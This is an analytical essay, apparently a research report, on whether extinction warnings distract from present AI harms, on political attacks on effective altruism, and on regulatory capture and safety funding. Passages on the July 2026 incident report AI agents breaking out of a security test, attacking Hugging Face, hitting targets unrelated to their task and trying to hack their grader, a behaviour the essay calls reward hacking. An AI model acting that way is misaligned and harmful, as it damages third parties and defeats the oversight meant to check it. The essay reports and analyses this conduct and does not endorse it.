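| More hype and investment | Yes; yearly funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not; executives already had power and money | Possibly |
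| AI companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Probably not | To some extent |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, so the company did care about a present problem. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that restrictive agreements kept staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Such agreements would be strange if the company wanted the public to focus on AI's dangers. Swoboda and colleagues also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

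They also doubt that distraction follows from the four effects. The amount of attention isn't always fixed, and a warning about extinction may lead people to look harder at AI in general. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize removing racist material from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover might consider that a waste of effort.

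Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They are right about the evidence critics had offered, but this doesn't show that the critics are wrong. Fear could bring in investment even if critics haven't shown that it does. The reconstruction also combines the four effects, while a critic needs only one of them. If companies did steer debate towards the future, the criticism wouldn't depend on whether this also attracted investment.

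Some of the counter-evidence is also thin or out of date. Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, a year after his veto. Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023) to show that interest in AI ethics held up. It is an EA Forum post that used Google searches and the continued funding of ethics organisations. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction. A sceptic could fairly ask for data from someone else, though none of this makes their reasoning faulty.

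### Where the money would have gone

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that AI ethics researchers often complain that extinction risk diverts money and talent from social harms, and that safety researchers dispute this. The difference in resources is large. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched a $500 million fund for work on AI and democracy, labour, education, security and the arts (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). An early round of grants, worth $18 million, followed in May 2026 (*Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*). Over five years the fund averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. This comparison is rough because the fund is only part of what people spend on AI's social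 effects.

The large funding gap shows that work on extinction diverted money from AI's present harms only if its donors would otherwise have paid to address those harms. If Moskovitz and Tuna had not funded AI safety, they would probably have bought more mosquito nets, not audits of hiring software. In that case, AI safety took money from malaria prevention. The new fund also shows that money for present concerns can grow while extinction is in the news, though it might have grown faster otherwise.

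The Packard Foundation, which helps fund the evaluator METR, also belongs to the new fund. A donor that gives to both sides, or a government research agency with a fixed budget, could in principle cut one to pay for the other. Nobody seems to have traced what such a funder stopped supporting when it started paying for AI safety, so the claim about money rests mostly on guesses.

### Who decides what counts as a danger

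Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that AI companies' safety frameworks can skew research even if no donor moves a grant. The leading companies publish these frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take if a model reaches them. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under most of them, a model that systematically treated Black mortgage applicants worse would not trigger any of those steps. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which tests people build, and that the tests then shape which research gets funded and published.

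Two exceptions show that a company can include discrimination among the risks its framework covers if it wants to. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a compulsory review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

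Some of this follows from the definitions, because social bias in language models is generally classified as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, and they added checks that don't depend on the classification. Among 254 papers that focused on race, for example, only three described the racial harm in safety terms.

Their best examples are studies of safety measures that backfire. Toxicity filters and alignment training can harm people who speak African American English, for example by treating ordinary speech as offensive. The researchers who found these safety defects presented them as an ethics problem, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could miss them.

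The same data are much weaker evidence that safety research has displaced ethics research. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69 and kept a steady share of ethics research. Safety overtook ethics by growing faster, which fits the earlier evidence that the two fields work in parallel and seldom collaborate.

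The data also suggest that company frameworks don't decide what researchers work on. The frameworks focus on weapons and loss of control, but only 28 of the safety papers at the conferences, or 1.3%, dealt with biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, scheming or the control of untrustworthy models. Most safety papers were about interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training. Safety researchers at the conferences gave little attention to either extinction or racism. Silva and Oduro left out company reports and preprints, where much of the work on weapons appears, so the frameworks may have more influence there.

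Some prominent people do rank extinction above present harms. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it is equally true of malaria and every other problem, and it doesn't show how likely extinction is or whether work on surveillance has to wait.

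### Power stations and rogue machines

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue that the rush to build data centres is a bigger threat than AI escaping control, because it adds to a present harm, climate change. By their figures, AI will account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the extra demand, while the world has to cut its emissions by 18% before the end of the decade for even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe.

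Hattiangadi and colleagues also think that talk of rogue AI lets companies avoid blame. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newspapers wrote that the agents had gone rogue. Hattiangadi and colleagues say OpenAI bears full responsibility, because it trained the models to persist, removed many of their safeguards and left them to exploit software flaws for weeks with too little supervision.

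Hattiangadi and colleagues are right about responsibility, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the models are. They call the behaviour "reward hacking", meaning that a system completes a task in a way its designers did not intend. Alignment researchers study this behaviour, and a machine can do a great deal of damage without intentions of its own.

The claim that climate is the bigger threat depends on their view that the chance of an AI apocalypse is minuscule. Their main reason is that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI. The lack of a roadmap is a reason to be unsure when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't justify near certainty that it won't arrive soon. AI's energy use can make the climate problem harder, but it can't be most of the problem, because 97% of consumption would remain if AI used no energy.

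Worries about extinction and about present harms can lead to the same demand, since someone who fears superintelligence and someone who fears new gas plants may both want fewer data centres. William Lawrence, whom Michigan voters elected to Congress in November, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

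### What lawmakers did with their time

Worry about extinction most plausibly takes attention from present harms in legislatures, because sessions end on a fixed date and committees can hear only so many witnesses. Nobody appears to have measured how lawmakers divide their time between the two. The available evidence is the record of which bills advanced or failed and the reasons people gave.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She found that senators neglected current harms, but she attributes this more to hope about AI's benefits than to fear. Witnesses, most of them from the technology industry, promised cures for cancer and help with climate change, and senators repeated the promises with fewer qualifications. Leach was looking for ideas that favour the industry, so her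 study can't show how much time the hearings spent on extinction. Two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes.

State legislatures have written more bills about present uses of AI than about catastrophe. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), frontier models and AI safety together make up 8.3% of that year's state AI bills, while high-risk automated decisions and employment make up 21.3%. But bills are easy to introduce, and the count doesn't show which ones legislators worked hard to pass.

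Legislation to protect children advanced quickly. Six states passed laws on companion chatbots in the first months of 2026, and legislators in 33 states considered such laws, according to Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions*. In Congress, a Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April. The bill would make chatbot companies check users' ages and would ban minors from companion chatbots, as Nhando (2026) explains in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. In June, the House voted 267 to 117 for a wider package on children's online safety, but without the duty of care that senators considered essential, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. That dispute was about how strict the rules should be and did not involve superintelligence.

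Colorado has weakened its planned protections against discrimination by AI. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on AI, which would have required companies to take reasonable care that their systems did not discriminate in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the provisions that were removed, including the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. From January 2027, companies will still have to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

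The reasons given for opposing Colorado's AI Act did not include extinction. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* describes steady opposition from industry, a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI that the federal government moved to join, and an executive order in which President Trump singled out the Colorado law. Musk has given money to the Future of Life Institute, so an AI safety donor's company helped defeat a discrimination law. But companies objected that the law was unworkable and bad for innovation, and Trump objected that such laws hurt American competitiveness and impose race-conscious rules.

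Connecticut is a better example for the critics. After two failed attempts at a broad law on AI developers and the businesses that use their systems, legislators passed a narrower one that regulates frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But the same law also covers chatbots and young people's safety, and New York's Senate passed a bill on algorithmic discrimination in 2026, so legislators did not attend only to catastrophic risks.

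Warnings of extinction filled the news from early September 2026, so any diversion of attention from present harms should have been strongest that autumn. The warnings did not lead to a federal law even on extinction. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers.

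Individual politicians often take up both subjects. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings that Leach studied, said that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He later introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to protect children, with Josh Hawley. He might have done more for children if he weren't also worried about superhuman AI, but it is hard to call him distracted from present harms.

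The new Congress, which meets in January, will be a better test. Crowell & Moring expect its Democratic majorities to press for laws on data centres, frontier models, workers and civil rights. If the frontier-model bills pass and the civil-rights bills never get a hearing, the critics will have stronger evidence, unless lobbying explains the difference as well as it does in Colorado.

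## Why do the White House and some investors call the same movement hostile to industry?

The White House and some investors call effective altruism hostile to industry because people linked to it want governments to regulate AI development and slow it down. That would cost companies and shareholders counting on rapid growth. Gebru and other critics say the same movement helps AI companies. Both views can be partly right, because the industry includes chip makers, start-ups and rival developers, and a rule that costs one of them money can protect another.

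The accusation predates the quarrel of autumn 2026. A year earlier, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* presented Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND, as a possible obstacle to President Trump's AI plans. A former defence official accused him of placing people with an "AI-doomerism worldview" in government. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

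### From the Hugging Face attack to the memo

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,200 agents took part, according to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Amodei later wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Two days after the disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

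On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people had signed by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. In late August, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

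Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in a thread on X, where he accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the decade at 10%, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly gave a figure above 10%, though he kept his job. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules that same day. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Musk answered "Dario is right", and Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access Amodei had offered, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

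Trump rejected the idea the following Monday. He wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). Hours later he phoned in to a live recording of the All-In podcast, co-hosted by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, took the call on stage, and Trump told him that talk of AI taking over was a hoax.

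The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. It also reports that Sacks described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. By 17 September, the news site Semafor was describing a "pro-AI meme campaign" with effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*).

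A memo attacking the movement began to circulate inside the White House the next week. A Trump political adviser who doesn't work there wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), though press reports have called it a White House memo. In the memo, the adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and of building an "AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called the ties around him and his sister "the Anthropic knot".

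Amodei does have ties to the movement, including his sister's marriage to Karnofsky. But Oxford philosophers and GiveWell's founders started it, so the memo overstates his part in its history. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of them to him. The list has no bearing on whether AI agents can escape from a test, so it was presumably included to make conservatives dislike the movement.

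### What the administration is afraid of

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes the attacks to the administration's fears that regulation would let China get ahead and that a slowdown could bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares. The movement is also an easy target for Republicans because 70% of the effective altruists who answered a 2024 survey leaned left.

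Officials disagree about how dangerous AI is. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were unhappy with that decision, and at their urging Trump later signed a slimmer version. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banks, a concern that doesn't depend on effective altruist ideas such as shrimp welfare or longtermism.

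Some of Trump's supporters also want AI slowed down. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders in demanding a pause, and Trump's pollster warned Republican candidates against unqualified support for data centres, according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026). Bannon can hardly be called an effective altruist. Opponents who say the movement invented the alarm about AI have to explain why it spread so easily among people who dislike nearly everything else the movement stands for.

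Other attacks concern who should hold power. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In both, he wrote, a few enlightened people claim special knowledge of the future and decide they must restrain everyone else, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). From the left, The New Republic also accuses the movement of deferring to a chosen elite, which it identifies as technology billionaires like those now backing Trump. It argues that effective altruism gives them a moral excuse for their wealth. Sankar fears the movement will restrict the industry, while The New Republic thinks it has helped make the industry's owners too powerful.

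### Tracing the links

The bloggers and student journalists who investigated the movement that autumn mostly traced money and personal ties. The Stanford Review made the boldest claim, that effective altruists carried out a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its reporters listed who took part in the events of July to September and searched for anything that connected those people to the movement.

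| Who | Part in the events | Connections reported by The Stanford Review |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley of Guidelight AI Standards | Supported the employees' letter | EA Forum account since 2015; job at Longview Philanthropy, 2024–25 |
| Encode AI | Supported the employees' letter | Money from Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute |
| Beth Barnes of METR | Her group co-wrote the report on the attack | EA Forum account since 2014; founded a student EA society |
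| Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research | His group co-wrote the report on the attack | EA Forum account since 2014; once dated an FTX executive who went to prison |

Some of this matters because METR and Redwood are supposed to judge AI companies independently, and readers of their report should know that the two groups come from the same small community. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Encode AI's general counsel was among three people who shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon clearly planned his announcement with the Journal, and he may have told allies to expect it.

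That is ordinary for a whistleblower, who usually wants a reporter to check the story first. It doesn't connect Coxon to the employees' letter six weeks earlier or to Amodei's essay four days later. Amodei would have been an unlikely partner, since Coxon had just told millions of people that Amodei's company was endangering their lives, shortly before the company hoped to sell shares to the public.

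The forum accounts are the weakest links. Anyone interested in AI safety might have opened one, including people who wanted to argue with effective altruists. The Stanford Review also mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but that fund collapsed more than a year before Hedley worked at Longview. It describes the employees' letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, but the signers asked for the means to slow it down.

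Even accurate links are poor evidence of a plan, because most of the field has them. If, for example, 90% of AI safety groups had taken money from a donor close to effective altruism, four groups picked at random would all have such a donor 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A reporter looking for connections among them would probably find that all four were linked, even if the groups had never spoken to each other.

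The same method would implicate The Stanford Review. Peter Thiel co-founded both the newspaper and Palantir, whose chief technology officer was attacking AI safety that month. This does not show that Palantir ordered the article. The newspaper does not report the kind of evidence that would suggest coordination, such as messages about timing, a grant made for the campaign, or a draft of Amodei's essay reaching the letter's organisers before Coxon resigned.

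Its theory also doesn't explain motive well. On 4 September, Stan (2026) had pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donations to groups such as Redwood depended on AI companies listing their shares. People who wanted that money had a good reason not to frighten investors that month.

DataRepublican, a conservative blogger, followed up on Bass's post about Anthropic's "regulatory capture machine" by announcing a map of the whole EA network. Such a map is useful for finding conflicts of interest. But a line on it could stand for a large grant, a former job or a seat on a board, and none of these shows what the people involved said to each other.

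In the essay announcing the map, DataRepublican argued that effective altruists need only a non-zero chance of extinction to justify almost any action, because they multiply that chance by an enormous loss. This is a fair objection to some longtermist arguments but, as Brennan pointed out in reply to Torres, not to people who think the danger is large.

DataRepublican also wrote that predicted catastrophes have never happened and never will, though nobody can know the latter. The essay says warnings about regulatory capture and conflicts of interest would not trouble effective altruists, because they want to control both AI development and AI safety. It gives no evidence that they want this. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should own none of its shares and METR's refusal to take Anthropic's money both count against that claim.

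### The movement's reply

Peter Singer at first thought the Defense Department's post was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asked how an administration that had set up a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He pointed out that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities GiveWell recommends, that GiveWell expects this money to save over 340,000 lives, and that Alan Turing was already warning about intelligent machines in the 1950s.

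At a conference in New York in October, effective altruists told AFP that they have no leader and disagree about what their values require. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said it would be false to say that "EA is AI safety", because global health has received much more money for many years. The difference is smaller than it used to be, since Coefficient Giving expects to commit about as much to AI safety this year as it has set aside for GiveWell's recommendations.

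Anthropic has responded by distancing itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization", as Curi and Caputo recall. The movement's support for charities that save children from malaria can't help Anthropic answer the charge against it, which is about who would profit from the rules it wants.

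### The regulatory capture argument

Critics on both left and right argue that frightening talk about AI leads to rules that protect the largest companies. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Warnings persuade the public and politicians that advanced AI is dangerous.
2. Governments ask the leading companies to help write the rules, because those companies know the technology best.
3. The rules require audits, security and paperwork, much of which costs a small company about as much as a large one.
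4. Large companies can afford this and small ones can't.
5. The leading companies therefore end up with fewer competitors.

Suppose the rules cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it on compliance, and one with $600 million would spend about 8%. California's and New York's laws avoid part of this problem by exempting smaller companies, though a company just under the limit has a reason not to grow.

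Malone News compares AI with meatpacking. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) disgusted Americans with its account of Chicago's packing plants, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. The largest packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it reopened European markets to them. They also got the Treasury to keep paying for the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the new federal requirements.

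The history shows that honest advocates can help large companies without meaning to. Sinclair wanted to help the workers, but his book helped the big packers. The meat may also have become safer, so a law can favour large companies and still achieve its purpose.

Unlike the packers, AI companies might gain permission to slow down together. Rivals who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that government regulation would let AI companies coordinate without that problem, according to Popular Information's *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession*. Each company now spends heavily on its next model for fear of falling behind, so a joint slowdown could save them all money while customers kept paying for existing models.

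Michael Burry, an investor known for foreseeing the 2008 housing crash, called the companies' warnings self-serving "hype and puffery". Goble, in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, thinks Burry may or may not be right, and prefers to ask who could afford to comply with the rules. Outsiders can investigate that question by reading a bill, but they can't know Amodei's motives.

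Richard Ngo, commenting on the LessWrong post *ai regulation is unsafe*, wrote that people who want rules against extinction risk seemed to have thought little about how regulatory capture could make that risk worse. For instance, a captured regulator might approve a dangerous model because the company that built it had written the test.

### Scott Alexander's three objections

In October, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger whom many rationalists and effective altruists read, answered the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calling it clearly false that companies warn of extinction to promote their products, distract from present harms or capture regulators.

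Alexander's main objection is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to be prioritized more. He also points to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, isn't worried, and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

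The survey, which came well before the events of 2026, is good evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the fear. It doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, which would require comparing academics' answers with those of company staff. The survey's publisher, AI Impacts, belongs to the AI safety community, so a critic could reasonably check how it chose and worded its questions. But it would be hard to produce over 700 worried researchers by wording alone.

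Alexander also argues that company leaders were worried about AI's dangers before they had companies. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race and hoped that AI developers could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the coalition would help the company raise money and win.

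The adviser was Page Hedley, who later helped with the employees' letter. This ties Amodei to the letter more closely than the forum account and the Longview job that The Stanford Review reported. It also makes a profit motive less likely, because the two men were discussing the same idea nine years earlier, when Amodei had no company to protect. Still, a belief held for honest reasons can become harder to give up once it is worth billions of dollars.

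Finally, Alexander says that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. Events since the summer mostly support him. Talk of extinction gave Sanders and Representative Greg Casar a reason to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and it made Anthropic a target for the White House just before the company listed its shares. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would make no sense if the talk were marketing. Hubinger's public warning shows that this discouragement has limits.

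Alexander's first two objections work well against people who allege a plot but do little against people who allege only an effect. The 1,580 researchers could all be sincere, as Sinclair was, and the resulting law could still drive small companies out of business. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint that talk of superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term doesn't depend on anyone's motives either. The objection that a plot would be dumb is relevant to effects, because it implies that the warnings hurt the companies, which can be checked.

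### Lobbying, share prices and draft laws

Companies should welcome the rules that follow from the warnings if the warnings help the industry, and fight those rules if the warnings threaten it. The two views also lead to different expectations about shares and laws.

| Evidence | If the warnings help the industry | If they threaten it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Companies ask for rules | Companies resist rules | They split |
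| Share prices | Shares rise when rules look likelier | Shares fall | Anthropic's value rose, but AI shares in general fell |
| Draft laws | Mild rules that replace stricter ones | Powers to stop the largest developers | Congress has received both kinds |

AI companies and executives have lobbied on both sides of the debate over new rules. OpenAI endorsed four California safety bills in September, and Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a political group that funds candidates through a committee called Jobs and Democracy, according to The Stanford Review. Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke to Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it, Hindustan Times reported. Musk was on both sides, since he also endorsed Amodei's essay. Trump is the politician who most firmly opposes new rules, and AI executives and companies gave his main political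 fund $42 million for the 2026 elections, according to Popular Information.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Anthropic's value rose by 55% between May and its listing in November, while its staff and chief executive were giving their loudest warnings. The warnings evidently didn't scare buyers away, but they may not have attracted any either, since Anthropic also had some of the best models on sale. Technology shares then fell sharply on 5 November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

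A more informative test would compare Nvidia's shares with those of AI developers in the first hours after news of a possible rule. Amodei's essay is a bad case for this because he published it on a Saturday, when markets were closed, and Trump had rejected the idea by the end of Monday. Anthropic's shares also weren't trading yet.

Draft laws are the best evidence, and they partly support the capture argument. In October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the bill weaker than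 the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A company that asks for strong rules in public and drafts weaker ones in private is doing what the capture argument predicts. But the people who objected were safety advocates. Their objection fits poorly with both the view that they work for Anthropic and the White House's picture of Anthropic and the movement as a single enemy.

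Amodei proposed tougher rules on 30 November, in a second essay on pacing. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published by the conservative website Hot Air, sets out his principles. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models, and the government could block training as well as release through an administrative process. He also asked for a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Hot Air objects that the outside testers would be Anthropic's associates. That could happen if METR and its neighbours received all the licences, but Congress could prevent it by giving the work to a government agency with its own staff.

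The Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, is a trade between the two sides. Leicht explains in *The Flood* that it would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal ones and make them easier to enforce. In return, federal law would override many state laws on AI, as the industry has long wanted. Whether that helps the industry depends on which state laws would be overridden. A company could face stricter tests for catastrophic risks but escape a state's rules on chatbots or hiring software.

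### Who gains and who loses from the same rule

Most of these rules would hurt some AI companies and help others. A law requiring evaluators inside every leading company would change little at Anthropic, which has already let them in, and more at a competitor that has not. A limit on the pace of AI development could help or hurt the leading companies. If every developer may improve its models by the same amount each year, the leaders keep their lead, which would suit Anthropic and OpenAI better than Meta. If the law sets a ceiling on capability that nobody may pass, the others can catch up, and the leaders lose most.

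Nvidia would probably lose under either version, because it sells chips to all of them and would sell fewer in a slower race. Investors in young companies have their own reasons to dislike regulation. Sacks's firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups and in Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Hindustan Times, White House officials were concerned enough to research privately whether he could profit from blocking rules. His investments don't prove that he is insincere about China, and the same is true of Amodei's shares and warnings about extinction. But Sacks's holdings help explain why an investor in many start-ups would consider a law threatening to industry even if Anthropic could accept it.

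## How do safety researchers answer the charge that their priorities are too narrow?

Safety researchers and their funders answer this charge in four ways. Some defend their priorities by saying that hardly anyone else was working on catastrophic risks. Others say that AI safety has outgrown effective altruism. Some philosophers argue that the field should define itself more broadly, and some researchers propose changes such as working with AI ethics researchers on shared problems. The claim that catastrophic risks are neglected is much weaker than it was in 2023. The case for a broader definition is persuasive, but adopting one might not change how anyone spends money.

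Neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction nor Scott Alexander's defence of safety researchers' sincerity answers this charge, because a field can be sincere and do no damage to public debate while still studying too few things.

Each of the four replies leaves different people in charge of priorities.

| Reply | Who sets the priorities |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are neglected | Donors, who decide which gaps matter |
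| The field has outgrown the movement | The heads of safety groups, AI companies and government institutes |
| Safety should cover every harm from AI | Researchers who know how to reduce harm |
| Safety and ethics should share problems and adopt stricter rules | Researchers, and the conferences, funders and regulators that enforce the rules |

None of them guarantees a say to the people whom AI systems affect, such as someone whose loan application a program turns down.

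### Is catastrophe still neglected?

Gebru told The Washington Post in 2023 that "the conversation is just hijacked." Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response. But the risks from advanced AI, he said, "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", partly because people thought them speculative. He compared them to pandemics, which had also seemed theoretical until the coronavirus. He added that present and future harms both arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended.

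That is true of only some present harms. The article mentions racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, and models trained on artists' work without payment. Levine's description fits the mortgage algorithms, since a bank probably didn't intend its program to turn people down because of their race. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them does so deliberately. Better alignment wouldn't help the artists, who need a law or a court. Even where present and future harms have the same root, that is no reason to start with the future ones, because a fix found for mortgage software might also work on more powerful systems.

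The claim that AI safety is neglected was strong in 2016, when, as Karnofsky wrote, the subject offered little money or status, but it is much weaker now. Giving by the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* should more than triple in 2026, to about $1.8 billion. An extra $1 million therefore increases funding by only about 0.055% this year, compared with 0.18% in 2025. By the movement's own formula, it does less than a third as much good as it did a year ago, other things being equal.

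Governments and companies are now involved in AI safety too. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, points out that the EU's AI Office gained the power in August to enforce rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million at Britain's AI Security Institute.

A donor can still justify the extra money if they think the danger has more than tripled in a year, or that researchers have become much better at reducing it. Neither view is absurd after the attack on Hugging Face. But those are arguments about scale and solvability, and a donor who relies on them should stop saying that other people aren't paying attention.

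Judged by neglectedness alone, present harms may now have a stronger claim to extra funding than AI safety does. The American foundations' fund for AI's social effects averages $100 million a year. An extra $1 million would increase that by 1%, about 18 times the percentage increase it would make to AI safety giving. The true difference is smaller, because universities and regulators also spend money on problems such as discrimination.

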